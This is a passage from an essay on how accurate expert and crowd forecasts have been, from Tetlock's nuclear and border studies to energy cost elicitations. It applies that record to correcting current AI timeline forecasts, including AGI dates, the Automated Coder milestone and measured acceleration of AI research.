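In the same interview, Tetlock said that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term, which is Amara's saying applied to politics. Some of his own data can test this. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) graded forecasts Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Thirteen people in the first round and 34 in the second forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast which national borders would change.

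| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that were wrong, specialists | 23% | 24% |
| Forecasts above 50% that were wrong, others | 45% | 27% |

Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting border changes. The results don't fit Tetlock's remark neatly, because forecasters expected too many new nuclear powers and, at every time range, too few border changes.

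They made one mistake that could lead them to underestimate long-run change. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years (1 − 0.9^5). Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years gave it a lower chance over longer periods than this calculation implies. Someone who makes the same mistake about fusion power could be reasonable about the next five years and too pessimistic about the next 25.

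The study by Tetlock and colleagues is weak evidence about technology forecasts. Only 15 of the 47 participants counted as nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects where little changes. Only five of the 42 nuclear questions and nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change within 25 years. They didn't measure thinking style, so the study can't show whether foxes keep their advantage over decades.

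### Employer, country and interview format

The best data on individual differences among technology forecasters come from energy experts. In *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016) combined 19 elicitations in which 215 experts estimated what five energy technologies would cost in 2030. They divided the gap between each answer's 10th and 90th percentiles by its median, which let them compare ranges across technologies.

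Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered by mail or online. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of people in industry. Europeans' ranges were 12% narrower than Americans', mostly because of biofuels. Ranges for carbon capture were 63% wider than those for solar power, perhaps because developers had built so few carbon capture plants.

Suppose an expert answering online gives a median of $50 and a range of $30 to $70. The equivalent range from an in-person interview would be about $53 wide instead of $40, and since interviews mainly lowered the bottom of the range, it might run from $17 to $70.

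Nemet and colleagues measured confidence, not accuracy, so their results don't show who was overconfident. Ranges are too narrow only if the true cost falls outside them too often, and nobody can check costs for 2030 yet. People in industry may give narrower ranges because they know more about building plants, or because they consider fewer possibilities. The experts who agreed to an interview may also have been less sure to begin with. Still, solar and wind became cheaper than most experts' ranges allowed, so ranges that extended lower would probably have helped. They would not have helped with nuclear power, which cost more than experts had forecast.

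### Do people with something to sell give earlier dates?

Predicting an early date helps founders attract investors and scientists win grants. That could explain why so many promises of driverless cars were too early, but the students who underestimated how long their theses would take had no such incentive. Todd estimates that company leaders' forecasts about AI have been only a little too optimistic.

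Private surveys give less support to the idea that people with a stake in a technology are always more hopeful about it. In Nemet and colleagues' data, academics gave lower best-case cost estimates than industry experts for nuclear power and higher ones for biofuels. For four of the five technologies, experts expected larger public research budgets to lower best-case costs. That expectation could reflect hope for a grant or a belief that research works.

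Nuclear specialists exaggerated the spread of nuclear weapons less than other forecasters did. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the specialists to exaggerate it, because the danger makes their subject more important.

The evidence about fame is better. The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* quotes Tetlock's finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. He thinks producers of news programmes prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup to one who says things will probably stay the same. If so, forecasters become famous because they are confident, and fame need not make them more so. According to LeCompte, Tetlock also considered the defence that some hedgehogs exaggerate to get attention, but found that this motive was unrelated to their thinking style or their accuracy.

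Employers may want early dates as well. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the Cato Unbound exchange that firms often prefer managers who promise more than they can deliver, because such managers push their teams harder and achieve more. He offered no data, but this preference would explain why a company keeps a chief executive whose deadlines always slip.

Researchers could separate sincere optimism from promotion by comparing people's public forecasts with their anonymous ones, or with what they are willing to bet. Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would take part, so their forecasts couldn't win them customers or viewers. The experts were still overconfident, so a good deal of expert overconfidence is probably sincere.

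### Does keeping score help?

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals, and Gardner and Tetlock credit their habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after quick, clear feedback. Participants in the Good Judgment Project also got feedback, because the organisers recalculated everyone's Brier score whenever a question closed. Practice seems to have helped them. Scores on a pattern-recognition test correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50, as one would expect if less gifted participants were catching up by practising. But every participant received Brier scores, so there is no comparison group to show how much that feedback helped.

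People who don't write down their forecasts can't learn much from them, because they misremember what they predicted. Tetlock's experts often recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had given, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes.

The evidence on technology forecasters is limited to scattered cases. Steinhardt graded the first year of his AI contest and then forecast the next year's scores well. Cotra publishes her mistakes but underestimated AI again in 2026. Kurzweil also graded himself, but his score of 86% gave him little reason to change his methods. All three chose to check their own forecasts, so they may have been unusual forecasters to begin with.

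Long-range forecasters get feedback too slowly. The average Good Judgment participant answered 121 questions in two years, while someone who makes ten-year forecasts may see only three or four rounds of results in a career.

### Why did superforecasters do worse than experts on AI?

Superforecasters have most of the traits associated with accuracy, yet in the 2022 tournament they forecast AI progress less accurately than domain experts did. Expecting fast progress doesn't by itself explain the difference, since people in the AI Digest survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than others.

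The superforecasters' caution about change may have hurt them. Tetlock's hedgehogs forecast less accurately than his foxes largely because they expected too much change, and Good Judgment's training told people to start from past cases. Expecting the future to resemble the past works well in politics, where things usually stay the same, but AI scores jumped in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues give a similar warning about their nuclear specialists, who scored better than the other forecasters because they thought nuclear war less likely and none came. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

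Alternatively, superforecasters may have known too little about AI. The experts may have heard about Google's Minerva model sooner, just as nuclear specialists had technical knowledge that generalists lacked. In that case, the superforecasters' habits did no harm but couldn't make up for the missing information.

The AI experts may also have been right because the tournament's experts were optimistic about their own fields, as their climate forecasts suggest, and AI was the field where optimism turned out to be accurate. Hedgehog forecasters occasionally get a bold forecast right in the same way.

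Later surveys suggest that superforecasters are not always too cautious. In 2026 the LEAP panel's superforecasters gave earlier dates than its experts both for AI reaching an eight-hour time horizon and for AI beating superforecasters at forecasting, and their dates for the second were closer to what happened. A lack of information in 2022 explains their earlier caution better than a fixed habit does, because people can catch up on information. But LEAP may not have surveyed the same superforecasters, and the ones it surveyed also underestimated AI's progress in 2026.

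But superforecasters don't always move towards the experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters hardly changed each other's minds about threats to humanity during four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, even though the organisers rewarded good arguments. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters had practised on questions where news kept arriving and an answer came within months, but they would not learn during the 2022 discussions whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100.

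## What does the record imply for AI timelines?

Current forecasts of when AI will be able to replace skilled workers range from 2027 to the next century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but many are also predicting different events, so a reader needs to know which event a date refers to before using past errors to correct it.

### What the dates refer to

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It used one of the more precise definitions of AGI, a commercially available AI system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert said 2050,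 with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% around 2057. A footnote in the announcement also describes a stricter standard, top human performance on the vast majority of tasks, so readers may not all have the same system in mind.

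The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both dates had moved slightly earlier again by August.

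Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than the Automated Coder, but its forecast date is earlier because they made that forecast seven months after the one for the Automated Coder.

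One forecast in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is just "AGI 2027." It doesn't define AGI, so whoever grades it will have to choose a definition. Another forecast, which is much easier to check, is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. The authors graded their ten forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

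In early 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI in about 2033, according to Sarma and colleagues. Their median forecast in 2020 was about 2070. Metaculus needs concrete tests to settle its questions, and the tests it uses set a lower bar than most definitions of AGI.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | 2026 |
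| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 or mid-2030, depending on the author | April 2026 |
| Metaculus users | AGI by the site's own tests | About 2033 | Early 2026 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace's team | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | October 2023 |
| LEAP experts | AGI as the panel defined it | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
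| AI researchers surveyed by Grace's team | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | October 2023 |

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people use it in ordinary work, and society changes measurably as a result. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. But different definitions don't explain all the disagreement. They also note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

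The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that assumption, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, so the milestone is more likely than not to miss 2027.

### Correcting a date with a track record

The simplest way to correct a forecast is to multiply the predicted wait by the timing ratio of similar past forecasts, or divide it by their pace. If AI progresses at 65% of the forecast speed, a milestone predicted to be 24 months away will take about 37 months (24 ÷ 0.65). At 75%, it will take 32 months.

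The table applies several corrections to a forecast made in December 2026 for a milestone 24 months away.

| Correction | Timing ratio | Corrected wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 24 months | December 2028 |
| *AI 2027* at 75% pace | 1.33 | 32 months | August 2029 |
| *AI 2027* at 65% pace | 1.54 | 37 months | January 2030 |
| Todd's rule for company leaders | 1 to 3 | 24 to 72 months | December 2028 to December 2032 |
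| Median driverless-car promise | at least 2.1 | at least 50 months | February 2031 or later |
| 2016 survey forecast of AI writing simple code | 0.6 | 14 months | February 2028 |

The answers differ by years because each ratio comes from a different kind of forecaster and question. The pace of *AI 2027* comes mostly from test scores, computing power and revenue, and the driverless-car ratio from executives' promises of finished products.

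Under Todd's rule, what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18. Multiplying longer forecasts by up to three assumes that errors grow in proportion to the forecast's length. If leaders are instead late by up to a year whatever the deadline, what they expect in 24 months will take 24 to 36, not 24 to 72. Too few of their longer forecasts have come due to show which is right.

Readers can also easily correct the same error twice. In August the AI Futures Project calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if AI kept to 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. A month before that, Kokotajlo had already adjusted his forecast for the slower pace, so a reader who divided the time until his new date by 0.75 would correct for it twice. Stretching Lifland's own 2030 median for a superhuman programmer would also have made it worse, because AI moved faster than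 that date implied.

### Widening a range

Multiplying by a ratio changes a forecast date but doesn't show how confident to be in it. If a forecaster's ranges have contained the actual outcome too rarely, the ranges should be wider, and how often they contained it gives an estimate of how much wider.

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 24 months and a 90% range of 12 to 48 months, but only half of past outcomes fell inside this person's 90% ranges. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the median and a 50% range extends 0.67, so the true spread is about 2.4 times what the forecaster thought. Because waiting times can't be negative, it makes sense to widen the range by ratios. Each end of the original range is a factor of two from the median, and 2 to the power of 2.4 is a little over five. The new range is therefore roughly four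 months to eleven years.

The AI Digest respondents' 80% ranges need far less widening. They contained 77% of the results, so the same method multiplies their spread by only 1.07, which turns a range of 12 to 48 months into 11 to 50. But most of the ranges were for test scores less than a year ahead, and the coverage may not be as good for questions such as when a company will fire its engineers.

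Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project made a similar correction by hand in August. The project's model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident, partly because of "unknown unknowns", and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which left more room for a late arrival. Three months later, METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress was surprisingly high, which pointed towards an earlier arrival. A forecaster who has been overconfident should usually widen their range at both ends.

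### Is AI more like a driverless car or a solar panel?

People who discount confident AI dates point out that companies promising a whole new product have mostly been late. An Automated Coder is a whole product in this sense, because any company would still need its engineers if the AI failed at even a few important kinds of work. On this view, AI that does well on coding tests is where driverless cars were when they first gave test passengers a smooth ride.

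Some evidence points to a gap between AI's performance on tests and on ordinary work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares AI's 50% time horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time, across settings. On tasks that are cheap and easy to check, the horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tests, though the researcher had expected about four times. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. If horizons double every four months, AI would reach a given horizon on those company tasks only four to six months later than on METR's tests. This estimate assumes that the trend covers every task that matters, but some of the hardest, such as deciding what to build, may have no test at all.

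Software also avoids some of the obstacles that held up cars. Engineers can catch many coding mistakes before anyone is hurt, and an AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to use AI on its own code. The driverless-car ratio is therefore probably too high for automated coding. It suits the LEAP panel's AGI better, because that system has to do well in every desk job, including law, medicine and others where mistakes have serious consequences.

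The opposing argument is that people have mostly underestimated measured AI trends, as energy analysts underestimated solar power. Ajeya Cotra's forecast is a good example because she knew about earlier underestimates. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, in January 2026 she gave a 60% chance that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be between 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. If the longest horizon doubled every four months from there, it would reach nearly 70 hours by December. METR's estimate was very rough, however, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

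Forecasts of fast progress have sometimes been too fast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that he had thought there were good arguments for a very fast year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. That didn't happen, though progress was about 50% faster than it had been historically. Greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

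The growth rate of a total can also rise when the growth rates of its parts don't. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company earns $10 billion and triples every year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third. Extrapolating that acceleration would overestimate growth once the total approached tenfold a year, the faster company's rate.

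Past underestimates of AI progress matter most for cautious forecasters, who made most of them. If the LEAP experts overestimate the time to AGI by the same proportion as the 2016 survey did for simple code, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to about 14, putting AGI around 2040. The same correction makes little sense for the AI Futures Project, whose members already expect fast progress and whose 2025 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures until this autumn. Applying one correction to all AI forecasts would therefore move one group's estimates in the wrong direction.

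### A short record with shared causes

The record may be too limited to support either argument. Most of the AI forecasts that have come due were made since 2021, and most of the misses came from the same surge in language models. These forecasts provide a good deal of evidence about how well people predict test scores a year or two ahead, but much less about whether anybody can predict when AGI will arrive decades ahead.

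Skill at short-range forecasting might carry over to long-range forecasting, but nobody has shown that it does. In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was unrelated to views about long-run dangers. Sarma and colleagues think that good calibration on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. Prediction markets have further problems with distant dates. A bettor's money stays tied up until the question is settled, and someone with a stake in an AI company can move the price of a thinly traded market.

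Agreement between methods has also proved a weak check. In August the AI Futures Project estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive from time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers). The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence, although the group admitted it might have been subconsciously biased in choosing its inputs. By November all three estimates had moved sharply earlier. That month the group again used several methods, and most gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. But most of these methods relied on estimates of progress at one company, so if those estimates are wrong, those dates will all be wrong.

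A well-calibrated forecaster's dates should move both earlier and later over time, because anyone who could tell in advance that their next revision would be towards an earlier date should already have made it. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both ways, with Lifland's median going from 2030, for a slightly harder milestone, to early 2032 and then back to mid-2030. The Metaculus median moved 37 years earlier in about six years, which suggests that its users took too little account of new evidence in 2020, or were very unsure. It doesn't follow that they are still too slow to update.

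For milestones inside AI companies, the record supports wide ranges more than moving every date earlier or every date later. Giving less weight to dates in the late 2020s is easier to defend for AI that can do nearly every desk job, because that forecast depends on meeting the demands of a finished product as well as on a measured trend.

### AI that does AI research

All these corrections assume that progress will continue at a steady fraction of the forecast speed. If AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, progress could keep getting faster, and a correction based on past forecasts would then give too late a date.

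Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at today's speed and the speed of progress doubles every twelve months. It will arrive in about 15 months. If the speed instead halves every twelve months, all future progress will add up to only about 17 months' worth at today's speed, and the milestone will never arrive. A modest difference in how much easier or harder research gets can matter more than any of the ratios in the table.

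The best evidence that AI research is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that Anthropic's score on a combined index of AI tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

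Counting models from every developer brings the figure down to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to tests. If 1.4 is closer to the truth and, as METR guessed, AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI is multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

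Data from OpenAI point the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly its base models predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown. This doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, though. OpenAI wrote that an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining could conceivably begin in 2027.

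Anthropic has also used ratings from its own models to estimate that AI, supervised by people, led 26% of its research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If the odds that AI leads a given piece of work kept rising at that rate, it would lead 90% of the work by early 2027 and 99% by the middle of that year. Driverless cars are a reason to doubt this kind of extrapolation, because learning to handle the last few rare situations took years.

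Even the present speed-up is uncertain. Kokotajlo's simplest model for the Automated Coder assumes that coding uplift, minus one, grows exponentially. In August he thought that AI was doubling engineers' speed, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and 21 months, until about May 2028. The date depends heavily on the first number:

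| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | Roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study | April 2030 |

The METR study probably underestimated uplift, because programmers who thought AI useful were less willing to take part. The staff survey may overestimate it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

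Faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same factor. A reader of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, instant coding can at most double their output. Coding ten times as fast would multiply it by 1.8. METR's estimate avoids part of this problem because it measures progress in the models rather than lines of code. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration in overall progress is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

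Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but didn't take part in its study. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's findings but gives less weight to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

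Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's study of the automation of AI research doesn't show that an AI researcher could quickly become better than experts at everything else. Sceptics think this would be slow because AI developers would need data from other fields, and METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also thinks that computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, some of the speed-up that looks like AI accelerating its own development may come from spending, and could slow when spending does.

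AI-run research does make older cases a worse guide, because solar panels and prototype cars didn't do the research that improved them. But Kurzweil was already using the idea of compounding progress in 1999 to justify dates that mostly proved too early. The strongest reason to take the idea more seriously now is that researchers have measured an acceleration in at least two companies.

### How fast can organisations change?

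Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will probably keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones, which fits Redwood Research's finding about easily checked software.

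Electricity is the usual precedent. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began adopting electric power. If AI followed the same course, an Automated Coder arriving in 2028 would transform productivity sometime between 2048 and 2068.

AI has also spread much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025 by almost half. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might speed up its own adoption, for example by doing the reorganising that slowed earlier technologies. But more use and revenue do not necessarily mean higher productivity, because a company can pay for AI long before it works out how to do without its old procedures.

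Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is strongest for forecasts of when AI will change jobs, growth and public services. It is much weaker for the Superhuman AI Researcher, because only a few AI companies would have to adapt. Their staff already use AI for most of their coding, and they gain more than anyone from changing quickly. A forecast of 2027 for that milestone and one of the 2040s for a transformed economy could therefore both be right, unless the AI researcher soon leads to AI that can also run the rest of the economy.
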